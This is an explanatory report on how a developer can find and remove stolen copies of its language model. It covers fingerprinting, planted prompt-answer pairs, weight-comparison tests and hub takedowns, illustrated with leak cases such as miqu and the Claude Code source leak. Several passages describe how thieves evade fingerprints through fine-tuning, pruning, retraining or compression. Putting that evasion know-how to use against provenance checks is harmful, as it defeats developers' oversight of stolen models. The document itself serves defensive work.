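Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested their identity check on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutes. That is accurate enough for a customer choosing a supplier, but an investigator who screened 10,000 innocent services with the same false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 300. A match can also be misleading. The check identified the Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints at all three companies as genuine, yet they scored about 37% on a medical exam where Google's own scored 84%. The researchers could not establish why.

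### Identifying a model from its answers

Researchers call a feature that helps to identify a model a fingerprint. Comparing weight files directly is more reliable, but a service that sells access doesn't normally hand over its files. The developer can still test the service through its answers:

1. Choose questions that the stolen model answers in an unusual way.
2. Put them to many unrelated models to see how often those give the same answers by chance.
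3. Decide how many matches will count as suspicious before testing any real service.
4. Send the questions through an account that the service cannot connect with the developer.
5. Repeat the test with new questions if the service looks suspicious, then check whether it is reselling access or running a distilled imitation.

Such questioning has exposed a copied model before. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Llama3-V, which was released in 2024 without proper credit to the model it came from. Its makers withdrew it after members of the public compared the two models' behaviour.

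### Natural quirks

Every model has habits that its developer didn't intend, and a copy inherits them. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for these habits in answers to multiple-choice questions. From 3,000 exam questions, it selects 40 that the original model gets wrong consistently and confidently, even when the options are reordered. It leaves out questions where an unrelated model tends to choose the same wrong answer. It then puts the 40 questions to the suspect model, with the options in several orders, and calculates how often the suspect chooses the same wrong answers as the original.

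In one example, a model derived from the original agreed with it on 39 of 40 carefully chosen questions, while an unrelated model agreed on 10. With 40 random questions, the derived model agreed on 32 and the unrelated model on 21, so most of the method's ability to distinguish the two comes from choosing the questions well.

Across 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1% on unrelated ones. Four older methods recognised between 7% and 19%. Changing the system prompt, the sampling settings or other features of the service made little difference. The models were small, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, and nobody had altered them to avoid detection. The 672 unrelated pairs were too few to show whether the method could reach a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

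In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena compare single tokens instead. They send the original and the suspect the same random fragments of text and count how often the two continue with the same token. Any two language models will agree some of the time, so the researchers also measure how often the suspect agrees with unrelated "control" models. They call the suspect a descendant only if it agrees with the original significantly more often than with any control.

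On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. However, most of these models had a parent to find. In a search of thousands of services with perhaps one stolen copy among them, a much larger share of the reported relationships would be false. Accuracy also depends on the choice of controls. With only four controls chosen at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real. If the stolen model is especially good at programming, the developer should include other programming models among the controls. Otherwise, the method may report a relationship between models that are unrelated but both good at programming.

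The developer can also use its own copy of the model, which outsiders lack. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts a question to the suspect model, then feeds its answer to the original model and several unrelated ones. Each of these models gives the probability that it would have chosen each token in the answer. A small neural network learns what these sequences of probabilities look like for each known model and measures which one the suspect resembles most. The probabilities are more stable than the wording of an answer, which changes each time a model produces it.

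With false alarms held to 3%, the method caught 89% to 93% of the copies and altered versions of three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Methods that inspect the weights caught 73% to 92%. Results for three ordinary chat models varied much more, from 54% for Llama 3.1 8B to 100% for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer should therefore test several methods on altered versions of its own model before a theft to find out which works best.

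The developer should also test its recognition methods on models it didn't use to design them. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes an attempt to recognise model families from the number of tokens an API counts in a given prompt. The method gave perfect results during development, but it produced a usable measurement for only half of the new cases and recognised only half of the related pairs among those. The paper recommends fixing the threshold in advance and recording "could not measure" separately from "looks different". A developer that confuses the two might clear a service that refused to answer.

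### Testing whether two models give the same answers

Instead of looking for particular quirks, Gao and colleagues compare whole collections of answers. They send the same 25 prompts to the original and the suspect, about ten times each, and calculate how much the answers overlap. Their measure of distance is

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers from the original to the same prompt, b and b′ are two from the suspect, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. E is the average over many pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. To see how large D could get by chance, the researchers can repeatedly shuffle the two sets together and recalculate it.

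In simulations, the test typically detected 77% of cases where someone had compressed or watermarked the model. In a 2024 trial on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

This sensitivity is a disadvantage when looking for a stolen copy. The test often detected a model's first round of light fine-tuning, so a copy whose refusals had been removed would probably be reported as "different". So might an unmodified copy run with another system prompt or other sampling settings. The result "no difference found" is more useful, but it doesn't prove that the models are the same, since the test missed about 19% of substitutes when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used it on endpoints they had set up. The test works best for confirming that a service already under suspicion is running an unmodified copy.

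### Planted prompts and answers

A developer can also fingerprint its model deliberately, by training it to answer certain secret prompts in an unusual way. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary-looking prompt and rank the tokens the model might produce next by probability. They skip the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and choose at random from the next three. They then train the model to respond with this choice, a sensible answer that it would previously have given only 1.4% of the time on average.

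Researchers planted 24,576 pairs of prompts and answers in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama without a significant loss of ability. Further training can erase some of the pairs. After fine-tuning on a common instruction dataset, a model with 8,192 pairs still gave more than 60% of the planted answers, and one with 1,024 pairs gave 77%.

Other designs spread the mark more widely. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes the owner's signature in a pattern of meanings across many answers, so the owner can recover it even if individual words change. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) plants a statistical pattern in the answers. The owner could still find this pattern after fine-tuning, paraphrasing and changes to the system prompt, while two older methods failed many of the same tests.

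The developer has to plant the pairs before the theft because later training changes only its own copy. It also has to plant them in every checkpoint worth stealing. If it adds them only in the last week of training, a thief who takes an earlier checkpoint gets a model without them. The list of pairs should be kept on a different system from the weights, since a thief who has both can train the answers away. Giving each cloud partner's copy its own set of pairs would help the developer find out which copy leaked.

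### How many matches are enough

Suppose the developer sends 20 planted prompts to a service, and an unrelated model would give each planted answer 1% of the time. The chance of at least m matches is

P(at least m) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from m to 20

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 20. The probability that an innocent service produces five or more matches is 1.37 in a million. Across 10,000 innocent services, the developer should expect 0.0137 false alarms, so it would probably see none.

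The same calculation gives the chance of catching a stolen copy if the 1% is replaced with the probability that each planted answer has survived the thief's changes. If that probability is one half, a copy gives at least five matches 99.4% of the time. The table shows the results for other thresholds, and for a copy that the thief has trained so much that only a quarter of the answers survive.

| Matches needed out of 20 | Expected false alarms in 10,000 services | Copies caught if half the answers survive | Copies caught if a quarter survive |
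|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 99.98% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 5 | 0.014 | 99.4% | 59% |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 97.9% | 38% |

The expected number of false alarms depends heavily on the 1% match rate for unrelated models. At 1.4%, the five-match rule gives 0.07 expected false alarms in 10,000 services, but at 5% it gives 26. The developer should therefore measure the rate on as many unrelated models as it can, especially those most likely to resemble its own.

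The calculation also assumes that a match on one prompt doesn't make a match on another more likely, which may be false. If the 20 prompts cover only a few subjects, an unrelated model trained on the same unusual textbook as the stolen one might match on a whole group of them. In an extreme case, the prompts might form four groups of five, where the answers in a group always match together or not at all. If each group had a 1% chance of matching by accident, the false-alarm rate would rise to 3.9%. The catch rate would also fall from 99.4% to about 94%, because one round of fine-tuning could remove a whole group of answers. Using prompts on widely different subjects reduces this problem, and testing them on unrelated models shows how much of it remains.

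Planted pairs can also run out. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues advise owners to assume that a pair becomes public once they have tested it, since the service has seen the prompt. At 20 pairs a service, 24,576 pairs are enough for only 1,228 services. The developer could use fewer pairs by first screening services for the model's natural quirks. If a method as accurate as Stemma checks 10,000 services, it will wrongly flag about 100. Testing those 100 would use about 2,000 planted pairs. A stolen copy on one of the 10,000 services would have about an 87% chance of being flagged by both checks, if their errors are independent.

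These percentages apply only if the thief doesn't try to hide the model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes, including the planted pairs described above, and evaded most of them completely while keeping the model useful. A service that doesn't match may therefore still be running the stolen model. A clear match on secret prompts remains strong evidence, because evasion doesn't make innocent services match more often.

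A match shows which model a service runs but not who stole it, because the operator may have bought the copy from someone else. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against using their score as the only basis for naming a culprit or taking legal action. The developer could cite the score when asking police and the company that rents out the servers to preserve their records, and keep the accusation private until those records support it.

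### Telling a stolen copy from resold access

A service that resells access to the developer's own API will match every fingerprint, because its answers come from the genuine model. To check for this, the developer can put a long random string in a question to the service and search its own API logs for it. If the string turns up within seconds, the service has passed the question on. The logs then show which account the service used, and the developer can investigate or close that account.

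If the string doesn't appear in the developer's logs, the result is harder to interpret. The service may have rewritten the question, answered it from a stored copy of an earlier reply, or sent it to a cloud company that serves the model and keeps separate logs. The developer should ask those companies to search their logs too. Some customers also have agreements that prevent the developer from storing their requests. To cover those customers, the developer could set up an automatic check before sending the string, which would look for it in requests without storing their text.

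The developer should send several strings, because a service can use more than one model at once. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they studied used open-source software that can route requests to different suppliers. If a reseller sends 80% of its requests to the developer and answers the other 20% with a stolen copy, a single string has an 80% chance of appearing in the developer's logs, which would make the service look like an ordinary reseller. The chance that 20 strings all appear is about 1%. The developer should put each string in the same conversation as a fingerprint question and focus on the conversations whose strings never appear in its logs. It should first check on its own copy that adding the string doesn't change the answers.

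When a string appears also matters, because prompts can leak. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and login credentials. Outsiders later visited the addresses and used the credentials. If a string appears in the developer's logs a week after the test, someone may have read the prompt and pasted it into the hosted model, even though the original answer came from somewhere else.

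### Telling a stolen copy from a distilled imitation

A model that another company trained on the original model's answers may have picked up some of its habits, so natural quirks are a poor way to tell imitation from theft. In the tests of Stemma, the researchers counted distilled models as relatives that the method was supposed to find.

Planted pairs are more useful here. An imitator has probably never sent the secret prompts to the hosted model, so its model would not have learned the answers directly. A high match rate therefore points to copied weights. The developer can check how reliable this test is by distilling its own model on a small scale and counting how many planted answers the imitation gives.

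The developer can also mark its model's answers so that it can detect other models trained on them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the hosted model favour the tokens most likely to leave a detectable trace in any model that trains on them. As with a text watermark, the output of a stolen copy would normally lack the mark.

| What the service runs | Random string in the developer's logs | Planted answers | Trace of marked answers |
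|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API, resold | Yes | Nearly all match | Present, since the hosted model wrote the text |
| A stolen copy | No | Many match, fewer after heavy fine-tuning | Absent, unless the thief also trained it on hosted answers |
| A distilled imitation | No | Few match | Present, if the developer had marked its answers |
| An unrelated model | No | Matches only by chance | Absent |

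Other methods look for distillation without any planted mark, but they need more access. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a model with an earlier version from the same family. For each possible teacher, they calculate

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

where ℓ_S measures how surprising the suspect finds the teacher's answers, and ℓ_R measures how surprising the earlier version finds them. A high score means that the suspect has become much better at predicting this teacher since the earlier version. In controlled tests with four candidate teachers, this picked the right one every time. Without the earlier version for comparison, the same measure was right at most 29% of the time for one teacher and never for the other two.

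Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, train two groups of small models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one only on correct answers, and check which group the suspect model resembles. Their test found every distilled model with a 2% false-alarm rate, but they tried it on only one teacher and one type of student. Both studies need the probabilities the suspect model assigns to particular tokens. Many services don't reveal these, so the methods are better suited to models that anyone can download.

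None of these checks works well against a company that distils the stolen copy privately and sells the resulting model. That model would give few of the planted answers and carry no mark from the hosted service. The developer may notice that the model resembles its own but find no traffic in its logs that would explain why. This could be a reason to investigate the company, though the company could instead have distilled the developer's model through resellers that the developer never found.

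### Copies that nobody outside can query

All the tests of outside services require a way to send the service questions. An intelligence agency that runs the stolen model on its own computers, or a company that uses it only for internal research, provides no such access and may never contact the developer's API either. These searches are therefore most likely to find criminals selling access and companies using the copy in a product, and least likely to find a state using it for spying.

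Suppose the developer initially sees a 70% chance that the thief is keeping the model private and a 30% chance that the model is running on one of the 10,000 services the developer plans to test. If the two-stage search has an 87% chance of finding a public copy but finds nothing, the chance of private use rises to about 95%. The developer can then put less effort into testing services, but it has no reason to tell hospitals or software makers that the danger has passed.

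An AI agent running on a private copy of the model might attack a company's network and leave scripts, notes or parts of its instructions on the machines it used. The developer could calculate the probability its own model assigns to this text and search its logs for the same passages. If the probability is unusually high and the logs contain no match, a private copy is one possible source. This would be much weaker evidence than a fingerprint test, because Yang and colleagues scored complete answers to prompts they had chosen, while investigators may find only fragments and not know the attacker's prompts. Companies that respond to break-ins should still save such fragments and send them to the developer, since they may be the only output of the stolen model that anyone outside the thief's organisation sees.

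## Finding and removing copies on open model hubs

When someone posts the stolen weights on a model hub, the developer can compare the uploaded file with its own copy, which gives much stronger evidence than querying an outside service. Finding the file is difficult, though. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) reports that Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were for generating text. A hub therefore needs quick checks for every upload and slower ones for the few that look suspicious.

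### Checks from cheap to costly

| Check | What the hub reads | How a thief can avoid a match | Honest uploads that also match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The whole file, once | Change one number, or split the file differently | None, in practice |
| Layer names and shapes | A short header | Rename layers, or add and remove some | Models that share a published design |
| Tokenizer files | The list of tokens | Leave the files out | Models that reuse a public tokenizer |
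| Numerical comparison | Some or all of the weights | Prune or retrain the model heavily | Models with the same public ancestor |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody can recover the weights from a hash, so the developer can safely give hubs a list of hashes to block. The developer should hash each array of weights as well as each file, because a thief can divide the same arrays among files differently.

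Common formats for weights start with a header that lists the name and shape of every array, so a hub can check the shapes without reading the rest of the file. A thief can easily rename the arrays but has to alter the model to change their shapes. People also alter models for honest reasons, and *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. A hub should therefore look for partial matches, such as many layers of the right width.

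A secret tokenizer found in an upload is a good clue because the list of tokens reflects the developer's choices. But it proves little about the weights, since a thief could upload the tokenizer with a different model.

If the stolen weights are in an encrypted archive, none of these checks can detect them except a match on the hash of that exact archive. A hub's staff could still ask why an unknown account is storing two terabytes of encrypted data.

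### Why a reordered file can hold the same model

A thief can change almost every position in a file of weights without changing what the model does. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden units, A and B, which do the calculations between input and output:

W = [1 2; 3 0]  v = [4 5]

The first row of W holds A's weights and the second row holds B's. If the inputs are 2 and 1, A calculates 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and B calculates 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6. The output uses the weights in v, so it is 4 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 46. Now swap the two units:

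W′ = [3 0; 1 2]  v′ = [5 4]

The output is 5 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 46, and the two networks also agree on every other input. But all six positions in the file now hold different numbers, so the hash changes and a position-by-position comparison finds no match. Real networks also apply a function to each unit's result, but the swap still works because the same function applies to every unit.

Pairing up the units before comparing the files makes their order irrelevant. One way to pair them is to calculate the cosine similarity of every row in one file with every row in the other. The similarity is 1 when two rows point in the same direction. The original A has a similarity of 1 with the second row of W′ and about 0.45 with the first, so the best pairing shows that the rows were swapped.

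A program will find a best pairing between any two models, so a pairing alone doesn't show that one was copied from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using the two separate sets of incoming weights that each hidden unit has in many modern language models. A thief who reorders one set must reorder the other in the same way or the model will stop working. The test runs sample text through both models and pairs the units twice, once for each set. The two pairings agree if one model comes from the other. Agreement by chance is very unlikely, because even ten units can be paired in 3,628,800 ways and a real layer has thousands of units.

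### How reliably the tests find altered copies

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including one where the later model had trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test that ignores reordering also worked after the researchers replaced individual blocks of a model and retrained them from scratch.

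These tests check whether two models' weights share a starting point. They classified two models as unrelated when the researchers had trained them on the same data from different random starting weights, and they would classify a distilled imitation the same way. Comparing weights can therefore distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled imitation.

Each result is a p-value, the probability of seeing a match this strong if the models were unrelated. One comparison of the two separately trained models gave 0.027, which would count as a match under the common 5% rule. Related pairs gave values close to zero, so a hub can use a far stricter limit, but the researchers checked the test that withstands reordering on only 141 unrelated pairs.

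Other methods differ in what they compare. *HuRef* uses the direction of a model's weights, which hardly changes once its main training has settled. One version compares the weights directly, and another compares combinations of weights that stay the same when the weights are reordered. *REEF* (2024) gives both models the same questions and compares their internal activity. *AWM* (2025) pairs up the two models' weights before comparing them. Ritch's method, Spanner, compares how each model's layers relate tokens to one another.

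Ritch gives results for all of them on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs:

| Method | Related pairs found, at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| AWM | 100% |
| Spanner | 96.7% |
| HuRef, order-independent version | 86.7% |
| HuRef, direct version | 43% |
| REEF | 30% |

The AWM paper assembled these pairs to test its own method, so the comparison may favour AWM. The false-alarm rate is also less precise than it looks, because 1% of 90 pairs is less than one pair.

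*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious problem with REEF. Tang and colleagues tested 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, classing a pair as related if its similarity was at least 0.5. HuRef's two versions found 92% and 94% of the related pairs and flagged no unrelated ones. REEF found every related pair but also flagged all 672 unrelated ones. Raising the threshold would help only partly, because REEF rated one model as more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its sibling (0.674). Tang and colleagues attribute the high scores for unrelated models to separately trained models learning similar internal representations. Their own method, which tracks how a model's activity changes from layer to layer, made no errors on these pairs.

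REEF does better when it only has to choose the closest match from a list. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both REEF and HuRef identified the correct original model in all 48 test cases. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), REEF's first choice was correct in 15 of 22. A hub also needs a method that can reject every candidate, since most uploads are unrelated to the stolen model.

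How much a thief alters the model also matters. Spanner gives a distance of zero for identical models and about 1.57 for unrelated ones. Ritch measured these distances between altered models and their originals:

| Change to the model | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Storing each weight in 8 bits | 0.020 |
| Fine-tuning (median of 59 pairs) | 0.141 |
| Merging with another model (median of 32 pairs) | 0.146 |
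| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 0.258 |
| Storing each weight in 3 bits | 0.528 |
| Pruning the width of the layers (median of 3 pairs) | 1.056 |
| Long further training (median of 9 pairs) | 1.441 |
| Pruning followed by distillation (median of 2 pairs) | 1.565 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and merging do little to hide a copy, but pruning a model and then training it for a long time can make it look unrelated. Spanner missed the link between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made this way, but Zhu and colleagues traced the smaller model's layers to particular layers of the larger one. *AWM* reports success after pruning and after further training on up to 5.5 trillion tokens, and *SELF* (2025) detected some heavily fine-tuned models that HuRef missed. It therefore makes sense to use two or three methods on an upload that other evidence connects to the theft. The thief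 may also have compressed the copy heavily to smuggle it out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is possible with little loss if the thief retrains the model afterwards.

Computing costs are unlikely to prevent a search. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each against one another would take 17 hours on one rented chip and cost $30, not counting downloads. At that rate, covering every text-generating model on Hugging Face would cost about $13,000 if they were all that size. Larger models would cost more to compare, but the hub could first use file headers to rule out most uploads.

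The bigger uncertainty is how well the methods would work against someone trying to defeat them. Ritch did not test Spanner this way. Tang and colleagues did test their method, but assumed the attacker didn't know which questions it used, so a developer that adopts it should keep those questions secret.

### Three leaked models

In October 2022, intruders broke into the repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image generation. Its image model, a version of the open model Stable Diffusion trained on anime pictures, soon appeared as a torrent, a download that users share directly with one another instead of through a central server. Users confirmed the leak by recreating pictures the paid service had made. They could do this because an image model starts from random noise set by a number called a seed, so the same weights, seed and settings should produce almost the same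 picture.

NovelAI acknowledged the breach the next day but had no way to recall the torrent. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, banned the developer of a popular image-generation program from its online community over allegations that the program contained leaked code, which the developer denied. Hobbyists kept using the model and merged it into others, and many later anime models probably contain some of its weights.

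In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them as a torrent. The files were easy to recognise because they matched those Meta had sent to researchers. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, including one about a GitHub project that helped people download the weights. By then a volunteer had written a program that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Converted copies stayed on Hugging Face for months.

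Some researchers who improved LLaMA published only the differences between its weights and theirs, because Meta's licence didn't let them share the original. Anyone with the leaked weights could add the differences and get the improved model. After a theft, a hub might likewise find small files that work only with the stolen model but contain none of its weights. Hashes of the stolen model would not catch these files, so moderators would also need to read the uploader's instructions.

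In January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a compressed language model named "miqu" to Hugging Face. People suspected it came from the French company Mistral because it used Mistral's prompt format and its answers resembled those of a model Mistral hosted. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. He said that the copy had a watermark and that Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2. Mistral did not force the copy's removal, and Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader credit Mistral. Other users converted the model to an uncompressed format and merged it into new models.

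Zhu and colleagues later compared miqu with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The same test gave 0.57 and 0.54 for two unrelated models of the same size. This confirmed Mensch's account of the model's ancestry, but it could not show that the file came from Mistral, since anyone could have started from Llama 2. If a stolen model was built from a public one, the developer has to show that the upload is closer to the stolen model than to the public one.

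Copies of all three models survived, but none of these cases tested a fast, coordinated removal. NovelAI and LLaMA spread by torrent from the start, and Mistral chose to leave miqu online.

### The Claude Code takedowns

A faster attempt at removal came after 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a public release. The leak contained no model weights. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that people had copied the code across GitHub within hours.

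Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the copies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law under which websites take down material after the copyright owner complains. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled 8,100 repositories. Many were legitimate forks (personal copies) of a repository that Anthropic had made public. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, which excluded almost 99% of the disabled repositories.

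One fork removed by mistake belonged to the developer Theo. It had no leaked code, only a proposed edit to another file, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). GitHub said in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that it would disable a repository's forks only if the notice explicitly included them, so the mistake probably began with a request that covered the whole network of forks. A model developer could easily repeat it by asking a hub to remove everything labelled as a descendant of one upload.

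A programmer also used AI to rewrite the leaked code in Python overnight, and the new version was still online a month later. Jenkins explains that its legal status is uncertain, partly because AI reportedly wrote about 90% of the original and American copyright protects human authorship.

Model weights are harder to rewrite than a program. An AI can read a program and write another that does the same job, but making a model with the same abilities takes a lot of training. Fewer people would also copy the weights on impulse, because two terabytes is about 33,000 times the size of the 60-megabyte file that leaked from Anthropic. The legal problem may be worse, though, because it is unclear in many countries whether copyright covers weights. If the hub's own rules against stolen material allow faster action, the developer would do better to use them than to depend on a copyright notice.

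### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Weak methods of comparing weights can also lead to false accusations. On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model. Days later, an anonymous group named HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived it from Qwen 2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The group had measured how widely the weights varied in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. Huawei denied the claim, saying it had trained the model itself on its own chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences.

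The correlation was weak evidence because the method reduced millions of weights in each layer to a few numbers. Two series can correlate strongly just because both rise. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 4, 4, 6 have a correlation of 0.96. If training tends to produce similar patterns from the first layer to the last, unrelated models could also correlate strongly. To judge the result, readers needed to know how often that happens across many unrelated models. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then accused the team of copying, but outsiders couldn't verify this account either.

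Anyone could at least download both models and try a better test. After the theft of a closed-weight model, only the developer has the original, so outsiders would have to take its word for the result. The developer could let an independent examiner run two unrelated methods on the developer's machines, with at least a hundred unrelated models of the same design included for comparison. The examiner could then publish the results without releasing any weights.

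### Removing a copy

The developer should save the evidence before it contacts the uploader or comments in public, because the uploader can delete the page at any time. It needs the files, their hashes, the account name, the upload times and any messages on the page. The developer should also ask the hub to preserve its own records for the police, such as the network address used for the upload and the list of accounts that downloaded the file.

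The developer can then compare the file with its own weights in private. Downloading two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at a gigabit per second, but the developer can start with one layer, which takes less than three minutes if the model has 100 layers of equal size. The hub can block downloads during the comparison and restore access if the weights don't match. A mistaken block inconveniences an innocent uploader for an hour or so, but leaving a stolen model up for that long could let many more people copy it. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, or about 4,000 an hour, and a famous stolen model might attract as many.

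Removing stolen weights quickly enough requires an agreement with the hub before any theft. GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy* gives some users about one business day to make changes before GitHub disables their repository. That delay is reasonable in an ordinary copyright dispute but far too long for a dangerous model.

If the file matches, the developer can ask the hub to take down that upload, block files with the same hashes from every account, and search for altered copies. The hub should compare the weights of suspected derivatives rather than rely on their labels. When Ritch checked 101 parent models named on Hugging Face, two had no detectable relationship to the uploads that named them, and several other uploads were closer to a different model than to the one they named. Relying on labels can therefore miss a hidden copy or flag an unrelated model. A person should review each match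 before the hub removes anything permanently, and uploaders need a quick way to appeal.

The developer should send the same hashes to other hubs, code-sharing sites, cloud storage companies and search engines on the same day, since people often move a file as soon as one site deletes it. Each site can check new uploads against the hashes automatically. The slower numerical search can run daily at first and less often later, and also whenever someone reports a suspicious model.

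### What removal cannot reach

A torrent has no central host that can delete it. Websites can remove links to it and search engines can hide them, but people who already have the link can keep sharing the file as long as somebody has a complete copy. A hub also can't remove copies from private servers or encrypted storage. If a server is in a country that won't cooperate, the developer may need help from diplomats or from the companies that connect the server to the internet, and may not get it.

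Casper and colleagues point out that withdrawing a model from hosting can still make it much less accessible. This does little against a capable state or gang that downloaded the file in the first hour, but it does more against people who would have tried the model only because a hub made it easy. Many programs download models from hubs automatically, and some hubs let visitors use a model without installing anything. Without a hub, a user has to find a working torrent, trust a stranger's file and wait about 44 hours to download two terabytes at 100 megabits per second.

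Removal also slows the people who improve a leaked model. On a hub, they can easily find each other's smaller versions, fine-tuned copies and instructions. If that work moves to private groups, fewer people can build on it, but the developer will also see less of it, so someone should keep watching the places where the copies go.

### Decoy weights

A developer can prepare for a theft by storing decoys, false checkpoints that look valuable, next to real ones. If a decoy later appears on a hub, the developer can recognise it immediately from its hash. Each storage system should have a different decoy, so that the developer can tell which system the file came from. Replacing the decoys every month would also help date the theft. The developer can give each decoy's hash to an outside lawyer or auditor on the day it stores the file, to prove that it didn't invent the decoy after the theft.

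If a decoy appears on a hub, that proves someone copied the file out of the developer's systems, but not that they also took the real weights or that the person who posted it was the thief. If the developer has already confirmed a theft, the decoy could have come from the same thief or from an earlier intruder nobody noticed. Finding no decoys on hubs proves even less, since the thief may be keeping everything private.

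Anyone who runs a decoy file of random numbers will find out within minutes that it produces nonsense. A working model makes a longer-lasting decoy, but the developer has to give that model away, so it should choose one no more capable than models anyone can already download. If nine convincing decoys are stored with one real checkpoint, a thief with time to copy only one file has a 10% chance of getting the real one, but a thief who can copy all ten can find it by testing them. An insider may already know which one is real.

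A decoy can show only that an intruder reached the place where it was stored. A different hidden mark in each stored copy is more useful for tracing real weights. Brown and colleagues found that marks in the weights themselves take few resources to add and are reasonably robust.

If a decoy appears, news reports may announce that the developer's best model has leaked. Saying publicly that the file is fake would calm customers, but it would also prompt the thief to look for the real one. The developer could tell the hub, the police and the main defenders privately, and avoid confirming or denying publicly that the file is real for a few days while investigators trace the upload. It should still ask the hub to remove the file, because an observant thief might otherwise suspect a decoy.
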